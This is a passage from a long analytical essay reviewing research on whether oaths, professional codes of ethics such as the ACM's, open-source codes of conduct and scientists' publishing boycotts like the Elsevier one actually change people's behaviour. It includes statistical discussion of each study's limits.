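*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested whether offering future managers a truth-telling oath to sign before a game would make them less likely to mislead another player. Among those offered the oath, 41% of messages were dishonest, compared with 56% among the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of participants who were honest throughout more than tripled, which is much less likely to be due to chance. The oath worked far better against selfish lies than against lies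 that would benefit both players. The second case resembles that of an engineer who comes to believe that breaking a pledge would be good for everyone.

Since 2015, Dutch law has required bank employees to swear an oath that includes a promise to "make the customer's interests central". In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent trained actors into 201 bank branches to see how advisers who had sworn the oath treated customers. Each actor posed as a customer who wanted an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings with no other plans for the money. Paying for the car outright would leave €4,000, which is more than the €3,800 reserve recommended by a standard Dutch calculator. A loan would earn money for the bank but cost the customer interest and fees.

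Weitzel and Kirchler randomly assigned 67 advisers to each of three scripts. In the first, the customer explained her situation, and 31 advisers (46.3%) recommended a loan more strongly than using savings. In the second, the customer began by mentioning the banker's oath and asking what it was for, and 20 advisers (29.9%) favoured the loan. In the third, the customer didn't mention the oath but complained that her own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how this bank protected its customers' interests. In that group, 24 advisers (35.8%) favoured the loan, which was not significantly different from the result for the first script.

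They take the contrast between the second and third scripts as a sign that mentioning the oath did more than remind advisers of customers' interests. That may be right, but the results for the two scripts differ by only four advisers. Kingsuwankul and colleagues also raise a less flattering explanation. Advisers may think a customer who knows about the oath is more likely to file a complaint, and Dutch bankers can face discipline for breaking it.

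Because every adviser had already sworn the oath, the study measures the effect of a reminder. It can't show whether the advisers would have behaved worse if the law had never made them swear. Several years after taking the oath, nearly half of the advisers who received no reminder still pushed a loan that the customer didn't need. Dutch regulators and policy experts had predicted that reminders would work better than they did.

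*Swearing to be a Good Banker*, a survey of bank employees and clients, found little confidence in the bankers' oath, and employees were particularly opposed. Almost half of the 198 Dutch residents whom Kingsuwankul and colleagues surveyed either didn't know that it existed or thought its existence unlikely, so reputation can hardly enforce the oath.

Better evidence on swearing itself comes from Dutch accountants. Heese, Pérez Cavazos and Peter (2023), in *When Executives Pledge Integrity*, used a 2016 regulation that introduced an integrity oath for people with a professional accounting qualification. They compared companies whose chief financial officer took the oath with those whose chief financial officer was not subject to it. The first group did less "earnings management", according to UC San Diego Rady School of Management's *Financial Integrity Oaths Reduce Corporate Corruption*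 (2023). The term covers accounting choices and business decisions that managers make to improve reported profits.

The rule applied to executives because of a qualification they already held, so selection is much less of a worry. The comparison still assumes parallel trends, which would not hold if companies run by qualified accountants were already becoming more cautious for some other reason. Even so, this is rare evidence that swearing an oath changed ordinary professional work, with stakes far higher than a few dollars.

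### Public gestures and later effort

Signing in public might also backfire by letting people feel that they have done their part. In one experiment in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza gave people a free poppy, the emblem that Canadians wear to remember their war dead, and soon afterwards asked them for a donation. People who received the poppy in an envelope gave more than those who wore it where others could see it. Kristofferson and his colleagues suggest that a visible gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one leads people to think about their own values and act consistently with them.

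The main finding compares public gestures with private ones. Popular accounts often overstate it as a claim that public support makes people do less than they would have done without it. The gestures were also tiny, so the result is weak evidence about a scientist who signs a boycott of journals she depends on.

The finding seems to conflict with the card game, where oaths worked better when the other player knew about them. The difference may be that investors could check the adviser's advice against her promise to tell the truth. People who wore a poppy had not promised to donate, so refusing to give didn't make them hypocrites. If that is the reason, an open letter is more likely to become a substitute for effort than a pledge to do something specific, because most open letters leave their signers with nothing further to do.

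### From a few minutes to a career

Very little of this research has involved people who build technology, apart from an experiment that showed software engineers the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. The most obvious difference between the experiments and a practitioner pledge is the time between signing and temptation. In the megastudy, even people who took the oath early reported their income soon afterwards, and the slight advantage of taking it at the last moment was not statistically significant. An engineer may sign a weapons pledge at 28 and get a tempting job offer at 35. By then she may barely remember signing, much as most of Rosenbaum's abstinence pledgers denied five years later that they had ever pledged.

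Temptation also takes a different form at work. A participant in the tax game gave up a little of her own money by being honest, and nobody was telling her to lie. An engineer who keeps a pledge may have to refuse a manager's instruction and leave her colleagues with a project they can't finish. The 2023 experiments by Zickfeld and colleagues provide limited evidence that this difference matters. In some groups, participants shared their winnings with a partner, so lying also helped somebody else. Participants with both an oath and a partner were not measurably more honest than those with neither. Among participants with partners, the oath still seemed to help a little, but its effect was only about half the usual size. These partners were strangers who had chatted online for a few minutes at most, and loyalty to a team after several years together is presumably much stronger.

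The experiments also differ from pledges in who signs. Experimenters gave oaths to whoever turned up, including people inclined to cheat, whose behaviour an oath has the most room to change. Few such people would volunteer to sign a pledge. Almost everyone also accepts that lying about your income is wrong, but engineers disagree about military work, and a signer can sincerely change her mind. An oath of honesty doesn't prepare her for a conflict between her pledge and her new view.

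In the Dutch bank study, the advisers had sworn up to five years earlier, but a single question from a customer changed the advice some of them gave. This suggests an experiment for pledge organisers, who could write to a random half of their signers each year, quoting the exact promise, and later compare what the two halves had done.

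## Whether codes of ethics change engineers' decisions

Unlike someone who swears an oath, an engineer may not know what her profession's code of ethics requires. Most engineers never sign their code, and many have never read it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted a code in 1972 and updated it in 2018. It intends the code "to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". To use it that way, an engineer has to know that the code exists, remember it when making a decision, see that it applies, and follow it even if her manager wants something else.

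### Knowing the code and remembering it

Many software developers don't know that the ACM has a code of ethics, so they can't consult it when making decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) surveyed 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Of these, 39 (37%) knew about the code, partly because about half weren't familiar with the ACM. Among 63 software engineering students, 24 (38%) knew about it.

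Principles for AI seem to be better known. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, found that practitioners had become more aware of ideas such as fairness and transparency. In Australia, the government's AI Ethics Principles helped shape practitioners' awareness, although nobody had asked them to sign anything. But the review counts people as aware if they recognise that these ideas exist and matter, which is much less than knowing what they require. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, in which respondents widely recognised transparency, accountability and privacy as core principles, but few practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

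Education may not be enough for the second step either. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) describes research by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi on computer science students who were taking a computing ethics course. Few of them mentioned the theories they were learning when they explained their decisions. Working developers may not notice that they are making an ethical decision. McNamara and colleagues had wanted to ask people about dilemmas from their own jobs, but concluded from pilot interviews that developers might not be able to recall any, or might not want to discuss them.

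### An experiment with the ACM's code

The researchers avoided both problems by showing people the code. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. Half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM's code, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. All participants then said what they would do in 11 short scenarios, or vignettes, each with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. Most of the vignettes came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. The researchers favoured ones that a small pilot group had disagreed about, because people don't need a code when the answer is obvious.

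Reading the code of ethics did not significantly change either students' or professionals' answers to any of the 11 vignettes. The table shows three of them. In the first, participants could agree to write software that evades a test, which resembles the case of Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution to legal levels only during those tests. The second resembles the case of an engineer who took home self-driving car code belonging to his employer, Waymo.

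| Answer | Students, with code | Students, without | Professionals, with code | Professionals, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Take data home on a personal drive | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Choose the first option in a vignette about intellectual property | 13 of 29 (45%) | 16 of 34 (47%) | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) |

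Professionals who had read the code were, if anything, slightly more willing to write the cheating software. Two-fifths of all the professionals would have written it, about twice the share of students. Hardly anyone would have taken the data home, so the code could not have lowered that share much.

After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might learn more from notorious cases than from a code.

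That may be true, but this is a correlation in a very small sample, as Anandayuvaraj (2022) also points out in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* Students who follow news about corporate wrongdoing may already care more about ethics. A student who had just agreed to write the software might have been reluctant to point out the resemblance. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, although it had been headline news since 2015. Most had presumably heard of it but didn't say so, which makes mentioning the scandal a doubtful measure of recognising it. Researchers could settle this by telling the story to a random half of participants before they answer.

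### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

NC State titled its 2018 press release *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, which overstates the result. The researchers wrote only that they had found no evidence of an influence. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) went further in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, citing the experiment for the claim that the code had had no impact on practitioners' work practices, which the experiment didn't measure.

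A calculation shows how much the experiment could have overlooked. Suppose that half of the professionals would choose a given answer without the code. With 49 people in one group and 56 in the other, the gap between the groups would vary by chance with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)) ≈ 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points.

A gap has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of finding one that large, the researchers would need a true effect that is bigger by another 0.84 standard errors:

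(1.96 + 0.84) × 9.8 ≈ 27 points.

For the smaller groups of students, the same calculation gives 35 points. These figures are a little optimistic, because McNamara and colleagues corrected for testing 11 vignettes at once, which makes significance harder to reach. The 21-point gap among professionals on intellectual property, the largest in the experiment, would have been significant if they had tested that vignette alone (p is about 0.02). But they were right to correct, because with 11 vignettes and two groups of participants, chance alone would produce at least one gap that unusual about two times in five.

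In Zickfeld and colleagues' smaller experiments, typing out an oath had an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, which would be about 6.5 percentage points on a choice that splits people evenly. McNamara and colleagues had roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting an effect that small on a single vignette, and would have needed more than 900 people in each group to detect it reliably. Their results for the cheating software are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in willingness to a 24-point rise. Still, if reading the code had shifted answers by 30 points in every comparison, some of the 22 would almost certainly have shown it, so we can rule out a large general effect.

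All participants learned that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what the ACM code adds to an employer's general statement. The gap between the groups might have been larger if the control group had joined a company that said nothing about ethics. Participants also only read the code, whereas people who take an oath make a promise.

Finally, the vignettes measured what people said they would do. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a meta-analysis of research on unethical decisions at work, unexpectedly found that several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted intentions. So a weak effect on intentions doesn't guarantee a weak effect on behaviour. However, participants in the experiment had no manager insisting on the unethical option, which should have made the code easier to follow than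 at work.

### Seeing that a principle applies

Developers can know a set of principles, agree with all of them, and still not connect them with their own work. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies developing AI. All six agreed that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but all answered "no" when asked whether their AI development practices did so. One avoided the word "ethics" because everybody understood it differently and could decide it wasn't relevant to them. Another thought the debate about AI ethics hardly concerned most companies, except perhaps Google and a few others.

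The gap was partly a difference in vocabulary. The same people worried about whether they could see how their systems worked, which an ethicist would call transparency. But only three of the five companies had taken clear steps to make their systems easier for their own developers to understand.

Newer studies describe a similar gap. According to *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), practitioners acknowledge that AI ethics is important but don't account for it in their practice. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51 for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. They concluded that companies don't do enough to implement ethical guidelines in day-to-day work. None of this research has a comparison group, and some guidelines may have prevented a few bad decisions that interviewees didn't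 think to mention.

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, argue that codes of ethics are bound to disappoint because they are abstract. They cite a comparison of 84 sets of AI guidelines, of which 73 included transparency. Almost everyone can endorse transparency, but a programmer can't work out from the word alone what to write. Gogoll and colleagues expect people given so little direction to pick the values that suit them, ignore the code of ethics, consult it only after they have decided, or follow their gut. This fits the oath megastudy, in which general declarations did little on their own.

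They also point out that a developer usually gets to decide very little. In their example, a company is building a robot to care for elderly people. By the time the work reaches a programmer, legislators have allowed such robots, managers have chosen to build one, and a project team has settled what it should do. She might still find a way for the robot to use video without storing the recordings, and a clear privacy rule could help her do that. A rule about whether to build such robots should be addressed to the people who make that decision, not to her. However, engineers may take this reasoning too far. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* cites Widder and Nafus (2023), who found that software engineers saw the ethical consequences of their products as many steps removed from their own work.

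### Acting against pressure

Even an engineer who sees an ethical problem may have strong reasons to carry on. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, 14 of the 22 respondents who put deadlines first said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Developers who prioritized high-quality work reported significantly less interference. These groups are small, and the developers were judging their own workplaces, but the pattern is what you would expect if pressure from above matters.

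According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen objected to management about the emissions software but didn't take their concerns to the authorities. The cars went on sale, and by 2017 the scandal had cost the company about $30 billion. Researchers estimated that the extra pollution had caused 59 early deaths in the United States.

The Volkswagen engineers who objected had already recognised the problem and spoken up, so a code could have helped them only with the last step, blowing the whistle. Under the ACM's code, computing professionals may have to do this if their superiors ignore a danger. Presumably few of Volkswagen's engineers had read the code. Even if they had, the ACM couldn't have protected their jobs or punished them for keeping quiet, so it would have changed little about what they stood to lose.

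A single case can't show how often engineers object internally and go no further. We know about the objections at Volkswagen because regulators later uncovered the cheating. When an objection works, the company drops the bad idea, and there is usually no scandal to investigate.

### Having a code and enforcing it

Research on businesses in general suggests that enforcing a code of ethics matters more than having one. Kish-Gephart and colleagues found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices once they accounted for other features of the workplace, but that employees behaved better where the employer enforced its code. *Good apples in good barrels* notes that the finding on enforcement rests on a limited number of studies, and reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If so, penalties may have the least effect on less conscientious people, who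 cause the most concern.

In contrast, another meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009), found that codes, enforcement and support from top managers all had positive and significant effects on ethical decisions and behaviour. The two results may be compatible, because companies with codes often have other things that encourage good conduct, such as managers who take ethics seriously. If a researcher adjusts for those things, the estimated effect of the code can fall to zero. This adjustment may remove some of the code's real effect if the code helped to create the better climate, but without it the estimate includes a selection effect.

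Individual studies are also split. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical choices in simulated decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. McNamara and colleagues modelled their own study on one of those two, Cleek and Leonard's 1998 study of business students. They also cite research by Susan Harrington, who found that codes had little effect on whether information systems employees would misuse computers. The employees' tendency to deny responsibility for their actions mattered more.

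Some of this disagreement probably comes from treating all codes as the same thing, whether new employees click past them on their first day or managers cite them when they dismiss somebody. Kaptein (2009) proposes in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* that a code's impact depends on five factors besides its existence, including what it contains and how often the company communicates about it.

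Licensing is the clearest way to penalize breaches of a profession's code. In the United States, a state board can revoke a professional engineer's licence, which bars her from legally offering services such as approving bridge designs. Doctors face a similar threat. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) contrasts medicine with software, where nobody needs a licence to practise. The ACM and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) cannot stop a programmer from working. In the model of keeping and breaking pledges, R, the damage from being caught, can be the end of a licensed engineer's career but is often close to zero for a programmer.

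We can't learn much about whether licensing makes engineers more ethical by comparing the conduct of licensed and unlicensed engineers, because they do different work under different laws. The Dutch accountants' integrity oath is suggestive, because it applied to people with a professional qualification. Anything similar would be much harder to arrange for software developers, who can learn at home and work from anywhere.

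Regulation can also enforce a principle without involving the profession. In Vakkuri and colleagues' interviews, the one developer working on a medical system said that strict rules made many ethical requirements a given. As a result, this developer thought about ethics even less, but patients still benefit from the safeguards.

### Codes of conduct in open-source projects

Researchers can study codes on a much larger scale in open-source software, where volunteers around the world work in public and project records show who joined and left, and when. Many projects have adopted codes of conduct that prohibit harassment and abuse. These codes cover how contributors treat each other, so they are less demanding than a code under which an engineer should refuse an assignment.

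Sun, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Adoption*, used difference-in-differences to compare 4,684 projects that had adopted a code with matched projects that hadn't. Adopting a code increased the number of new contributors by roughly 2% over one month, 8% over three months and 11% over a year. It also increased the number of existing contributors who stopped contributing, by roughly 2% over one month and 4% over three.

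Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect on departures is mostly short-lived. That conclusion is less certain than the effect on newcomers. Their full-year estimate was larger, at about 6%, but it wasn't statistically significant because far fewer projects had enough data.

The matched projects were similar in age, programming language, popularity and size, but in most of the comparisons, those that later adopted a code were already attracting about 5% more newcomers. The method accounts for a constant gap, but the researchers matched the trend in newcomers only over the three weeks before adoption. Maintainers who expect their project to grow might write a code to prepare for the newcomers, so growth could follow the code without being caused by it.

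These results also don't show whether anyone behaved better. New contributors may see a code as a sign that a project is safe, and some existing contributors may resent it, before it has changed how anyone behaves. Sun and colleagues cite two studies, covering 500 and 149 projects, in which adopting a code had no significant effect on diversity or women's participation, and another that found codes could help.

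Most projects also seem to do little with a code once they have it. In a wider sample of 158,735 projects, over 75% had never revised theirs. *A Bot-based Approach to Manage Codes of Conduct in Open-Source Projects* (Cobos and Izquierdo, 2025) describes both adoption and enforcement as still limited, and proposes software that would monitor discussions for breaches. Coraline Ada Ehmke, who wrote the most widely used template, the Contributor Covenant, told Eye on Design in *Are Codes of Conduct Changing the Diversity Stats in Open Source* that a code without an enforcement plan is worse than no code. One reason to agree is that such a code could persuade vulnerable people to join a project that won't protect them.

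Some projects have taken this advice. Before adopting the latest version of the Covenant, the web development project Django (2026) updated its enforcement manual and its guidelines for reporting breaches. Some evidence suggests that this kind of organisation matters. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), which covers 124,757 conversations in 340 projects, found substantially more toxicity in projects with fewer administrators and less organisational backing. But projects with more administrators may differ in many other ways. Toxicity was also rare everywhere, at 0.76% overall, so researchers would need a great many conversations to see whether a code reduced it.

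### Refusal, teaching and discipline

Defenders of codes could fairly object that most of this research sets too high a standard, since few people expect an engineer to read a page of principles and immediately choose differently. The philosopher Michael Davis, whom Gogoll and colleagues quote, argued that a code is central to advising engineers, judging their conduct and understanding engineering as a profession. On this view, a code is useful because people can cite it when they discipline a colleague, teach students or refuse an order.

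The evidence is strongest for enforcement, which both meta-analyses found was associated with better conduct. An employer can hardly enforce rules it hasn't written down, so this is a good argument for an employer's code. It is a weaker argument for the ACM's code, which most employers have no obligation to enforce.

There is little evidence that teaching changes engineers' decisions. The students in Hedayati-Mehdiabadi's study rarely used what they were learning, and the apparent benefit of knowing the Volkswagen story may have come from other differences between the students who mentioned it and those who didn't. A course could still affect decisions years later, when a former student meets a problem she remembers from class, but a study of current students can't detect such effects.

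A code seems most likely to help an individual engineer when she already wants to refuse, but researchers have hardly tested this. She can say "our code doesn't allow this" instead of accusing her manager of doing wrong, which should make refusing easier. In 57 interviews about business codes, Mark Schwartz found that people could see a code as a shield, among other things, and that fewer than half of the codes influenced behaviour. That would still be a respectable success rate for a document that costs very little to produce.

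McNamara and colleagues couldn't have observed engineers citing a code to refuse an assignment, because their participants responded to vignettes and didn't have to face a real manager. No one has counted how often engineers do this or how often the refusal succeeds. An engineer who relies on her employer's rules also depends on the employer to keep them in place. Google, for example, removed its ban on weapons from its AI principles in 2025.

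## Whether scientists who sign boycotts keep to them

Publishing boycotts are easier to check than refusals at work. Researchers have followed up the signers of one, the Cost of Knowledge campaign against the scientific publisher Elsevier. In January 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote on his blog that he had been quietly avoiding Elsevier's journals for years, and suggested a website where others could publicly refuse to work with the company. Tyler Neylon built one within days. *Mathematicians Take a Stand* (Arnold and Cohn, 2012) lists high prices and the sale of journals in large bundles among the complaints. Many signers also objected to Elsevier's support for the Research Works Act, a bill that would have stopped the US government from requiring free access to research it had funded.

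Signers could promise to stop publishing in Elsevier's journals, refereeing for them (assessing other people's submissions), editing them, or any combination of these. More than 2,000 people signed in the first week. *The Cost of Knowledge* (Baez, 2012) reports that 4,760 people had signed by 9 February, and that only 20% of them were mathematicians.

### Matching signatures to publications

About four years into the Elsevier boycott, Heyman, Moors and Storms checked whether signers who had promised not to publish with the company had kept their word (*On the Cost of Knowledge*, 2016). Over 80% of the nearly 16,000 signers had made that promise. Looking people up is slow, so the researchers checked only chemistry and psychology, with about 500 signers each.

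Neylon gave the researchers the dates of the signatures. They then searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate, personal websites and similar sources for everything each signer had published since. Most Elsevier articles include the date the journal received the manuscript, so the researchers could usually tell whether a signer had submitted it before or after signing.

| Signer's record since signing | Share of signers |
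| --- | --- |
| Published with Elsevier | 23% |
| Published, but only elsewhere | 37% |
| Published nothing that the researchers could find | 19% |
| Researchers could not identify the person | 21% |

Only the people in the first two rows had conduct to check. Among them, the share who had broken the promise was

23 / (23 + 37) = 38%,

so the follow-through rate was 62%. The signers whom nobody could identify make this less certain. If all of them had published with Elsevier, the share of broken pledges would be 44/81, or 54%. If all of them had published only elsewhere, it would be 23/81, or 28%.

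Heyman and his colleagues warn that the 38% figure may be unfair to signers, because many didn't choose the journal. In chemistry and psychology, a paper's first or last author often decides where to send it. Signers held neither position in 65% of the chemistry cases and 46% of the psychology cases. A few noted when they signed that they might not always have a say. A co-author can still take her name off a paper, but she then loses credit for her work and may annoy her colleagues.

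Control over where to publish may also explain why chemists seemed less likely than psychologists to keep the pledge. Among all signers, 29% of chemists and 17% of psychologists had published with Elsevier. The figures fall to roughly 10% in chemistry (35% of 29%) and 9% in psychology (54% of 17%) if we count only those who did so as sole, first or last author. This adjustment is crude, since a signer may have led one Elsevier paper and had a smaller role in another, but it suggests that chemists and psychologists were about equally likely to break the pledge when the choice was theirs. By this narrower measure, about 16% of publishing signers in the two fields broke it.

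Some of the others may not have realised they were dealing with Elsevier. Cell Press, which publishes *Cell* and *Neuron*, used to be independent, and its journals still don't look like Elsevier's. Signers may also have thought an open-access article, which anyone can read for free, fit the aims of a campaign about access.

The 38% figure may also understate how many signers broke the pledge. The researchers had at most four years of publications to examine, so they would have missed anyone who gave in later. They could count only papers that Elsevier's journals accepted, so a signer whose only submission was rejected was counted as keeping the pledge. When an article didn't show whether the signer had submitted it before or after signing, they didn't count it as a breach, even where a breach seemed fairly obvious.

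They also checked only the promise about publishing. Journals normally keep referees' names secret, so outsiders can't check the promise not to review. In *Why I still won't review for or publish with Elsevier*, Yarkoni (2016) discloses that he reviewed two papers for Elsevier journals in the four years after he signed. Both built heavily on his research, and he doubted that the editors could find another suitable reviewer. Few other signers have published their exceptions.

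### What the follow-through rate leaves out

Heyman and his colleagues studied only signers, so their study can't show whether signing changed where people published. Gowers, for example, was already avoiding Elsevier, so he could count as having kept the pledge without changing anything.

Yarkoni's case is harder to interpret. He stopped publishing with Elsevier when he signed, but he describes the company's support for the Research Works Act as the last straw, so he might have stopped even if there had been nothing to sign. Comparing his record before and after signing wouldn't show whether the pledge changed his behavior.

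Signing can also greatly change the behavior of scientists who break the pledge. A chemist who used to send half her papers to Elsevier, and has sent it one out of ten since signing, has broken her pledge. She lowers the follow-through rate as much as a colleague who signed and changed nothing.

Some arithmetic shows how little the 38% tells us without a comparison. Suppose Elsevier publishes a quarter of the papers in a field, and scientists who haven't signed choose journals without caring who owns them. The chance that such a scientist publishes at least one of her next five papers with Elsevier is

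1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%.

A scientist who was indifferent to the boycott and published only two papers would have a 44% chance of breaching it. The signers' breach rate of 38% is only slightly lower than we'd expect from indifferent scientists if they typically published two papers each, but half what we'd expect if they published five. Heyman and his colleagues don't report how many papers their signers had published.

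A better study would use difference-in-differences, matching each signer with non-signers in the same field who were at a similar career stage and had been publishing with Elsevier about as often. It might also count only papers with the scientist as first or last author. This design would deal with Gowers's case but would not fully solve Yarkoni's. The necessary data are public, but no published study appears to have made this comparison.

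Figures for a whole profession can't show whether the scientists who signed a boycott kept to it. Mourrat (2019), in *On the share of mathematics published by Elsevier and Springer*, found that among the 100 mathematics journals with the most citations per article, the share of articles published by Elsevier or Springer rose from about 32% in 2000 to 46% in 2017. This rise doesn't prove that the boycott of Elsevier failed. The 2017 figure is an average over 2012 to 2016, it includes Springer, which nobody had pledged to avoid, and Mourrat warns against drawing conclusions about anything that happened after 2012.

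The boycott was probably too small to show up in totals like these. Heyman and his colleagues estimated that if other fields resembled chemistry and psychology, about 5,000 researchers were clearly keeping the pledge by publishing elsewhere.

### Concessions, resignations and cancelled contracts

Elsevier made its main concession long before anyone could know whether signers would keep their promises. On 27 February 2012, about five weeks after Gowers's post, it withdrew its support for the Research Works Act, and the bill's sponsors in Congress abandoned it the same day. Chemistry World reported that Elsevier attributed the decision to concerns among some of its journals' authors, editors and reviewers. That is good evidence that researchers' protests mattered, although other publishers had also publicly opposed the bill. The signers had hardly had time to withhold papers, so Elsevier must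 have been reacting to the threat and the bad publicity.

Arnold and Cohn list several smaller concessions. Elsevier announced a target price of 50 to 60 cents a page for its mathematics journals, which was still about twice what comparable journals charged. It opened older issues of fourteen of these journals to everyone and allowed authors to post accepted manuscripts on the arXiv, a free online archive.

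These concessions may also have slowed signing. Shieber (2012), in *Have scientists lost interest again?*, found that the number of new signatures per day fell considerably in the weeks after Elsevier stopped supporting the bill. He couldn't tell whether the announcement was responsible, because the rate had already been declining. Press coverage later brought new surges in signatures, and the list passed 10,000 names on 23 April.

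Some editors left their posts. According to Geist, Winston Hide stepped down from the editorial board of *Genomics* in May 2012 over the journal's lack of open access. In 2015 the whole board of the linguistics journal *Lingua* resigned and founded an open-access replacement, *Glossa*. Elsevier appointed new editors and kept *Lingua* going. It is hard to know how much the boycott contributed to these departures, because entire boards had resigned from Elsevier journals over prices in 1999, 2003 and 2006, before the boycott began. Board resignations have continued since. *Diamond Open Access* (2026) describes several boards that left Elsevier and Springer to start combinatorics journals that are free for authors and readers.

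Heyman and his colleagues doubted that individual signers could achieve much more without help from universities and funders. Dutch universities had started their own boycott in 2015, asking editors to resign, and soon reached an agreement with Elsevier to gradually make Dutch scientists' articles open to all. In Germany, around 200 institutions gave up their contracts with Elsevier when negotiations failed, and the company cut off their access to new issues in July 2018.

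Fraser, Hobert and colleagues (2021), in *No Deal*, examined about 410,000 articles from these German institutions to see whether researchers who lost access to Elsevier's journals stopped publishing in them. Elsevier's share of the articles fell from 25.3% in 2015 to 20.6% in 2020, with the largest drops in the last two years, after the cut-off. The researchers did not have to sign anything, so universities may be able to achieve more by cancelling contracts than campaigners can by collecting signatures.

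The fall in Elsevier's share is not enough to conclude that researchers left in anger over the cut-off. The share had been falling since 2016, and it fell faster after the cut-off in only 10 of 22 disciplines. German universities had also signed agreements with Wiley in 2019 and Springer Nature in 2020 that made it easier to publish open-access articles with those companies. Some researchers may have left Elsevier because they had a better offer elsewhere. Fraser and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no comparison group of unaffected institutions.

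### Somewhere else to publish

The importance of alternatives is even clearer in an earlier campaign, the open letter that launched the Public Library of Science (PLoS). Biologists began circulating it in 2000. *Early history*, the organisation's own account, records that signers pledged that from September 2001 they would "publish in, edit or review for, and personally subscribe to only" journals that made their research freely available within six months. This was much more demanding than boycotting Elsevier, because signers would have to leave every journal that refused, whoever owned it.

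Most journals did refuse the pledge's conditions. On 31 August 2001, the day before the pledge took effect, the organisers wrote to the 26,000 people who had signed so far and acknowledged that too few journals had met the conditions to publish all of the signers' work (Public Library of Science, 2001). They asked signers to "make every effort" to use those journals and otherwise to choose the closest available option. An article that would have broken the original pledge could now be consistent with the revised one if its author had tried hard enough to use a journal that met the conditions, and nobody can check that effort from a list of publications.

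About 34,000 people eventually signed. No published study appears to have followed them up, so there is no follow-through rate to compare with the 62% for Elsevier. Downes summarises an article from the time as reporting little change in behaviour, but that is a second-hand impression. A reader commenting on Geist (2012), in *Elsevier Publishing Boycott Gathers Steam Among Academics*, asked why 34,000 researchers had threatened to boycott their journals when they could have posted their own articles online. The question is reasonable, since posting an article is far easier than giving up a favourite journal.

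The organisers responded mainly by creating the journals they had wanted others to provide. In the same letter, they announced plans for a non-profit publisher, explaining that the publishers' resistance had convinced them that scientists must do the publishing themselves. The thousands of signatories were potential authors and readers for the new journals, and that may have mattered more than whether they kept the pledge.

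Machine learning researchers already had plenty of free outlets when they started a boycott in April 2018. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, released a statement whose signers promised not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature was about to launch. The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018) reported more than 2,000 signatures within days. Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018) quotes a Science report that put the number at about 3,000 by 15 May.

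These signers were giving up very little. Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) reported that virtually all the places where they published were free to read. The field's leading conferences charged nothing for access to papers, and it had had a free journal since 2001, when the board of an older journal resigned to found it. Petrowicz's *Launch of Nature Machine Intelligence* (2019) confirms that Springer Nature launched the journal in January 2019 despite the boycott.

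There seems to be no study of whether the signers stayed away from the journal. Such a study would be simple, because it would involve checking only one journal, but the follow-through rate would be almost meaningless. Suppose 2% of the signers would have published there in its first five years if they had never signed. Even if the pledge had no effect, 98% would appear to have kept it. The Elsevier pledge is a better test because its signers had so many opportunities to break it.

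### Who pays for a boycott

Alternatives to boycotted journals help a scientist only if the people who decide on her career respect them. As Gowers explained in Times Higher Education's *Site disruption*, journals take a long time to build reputations, and mathematicians rely on those reputations to judge each other quickly. A professor with a permanent job has less to fear from such judgements than a student about to look for one.

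Yarkoni found that keeping his pledge had "essentially no impact" on his professional life. Two or three times, he had to think a little longer about where to send a paper. His experience shows that a boycott can do little harm to a career in a field with many good journals, but a researcher who had missed out on a job because of the pledge would be less likely to write a post recommending it.

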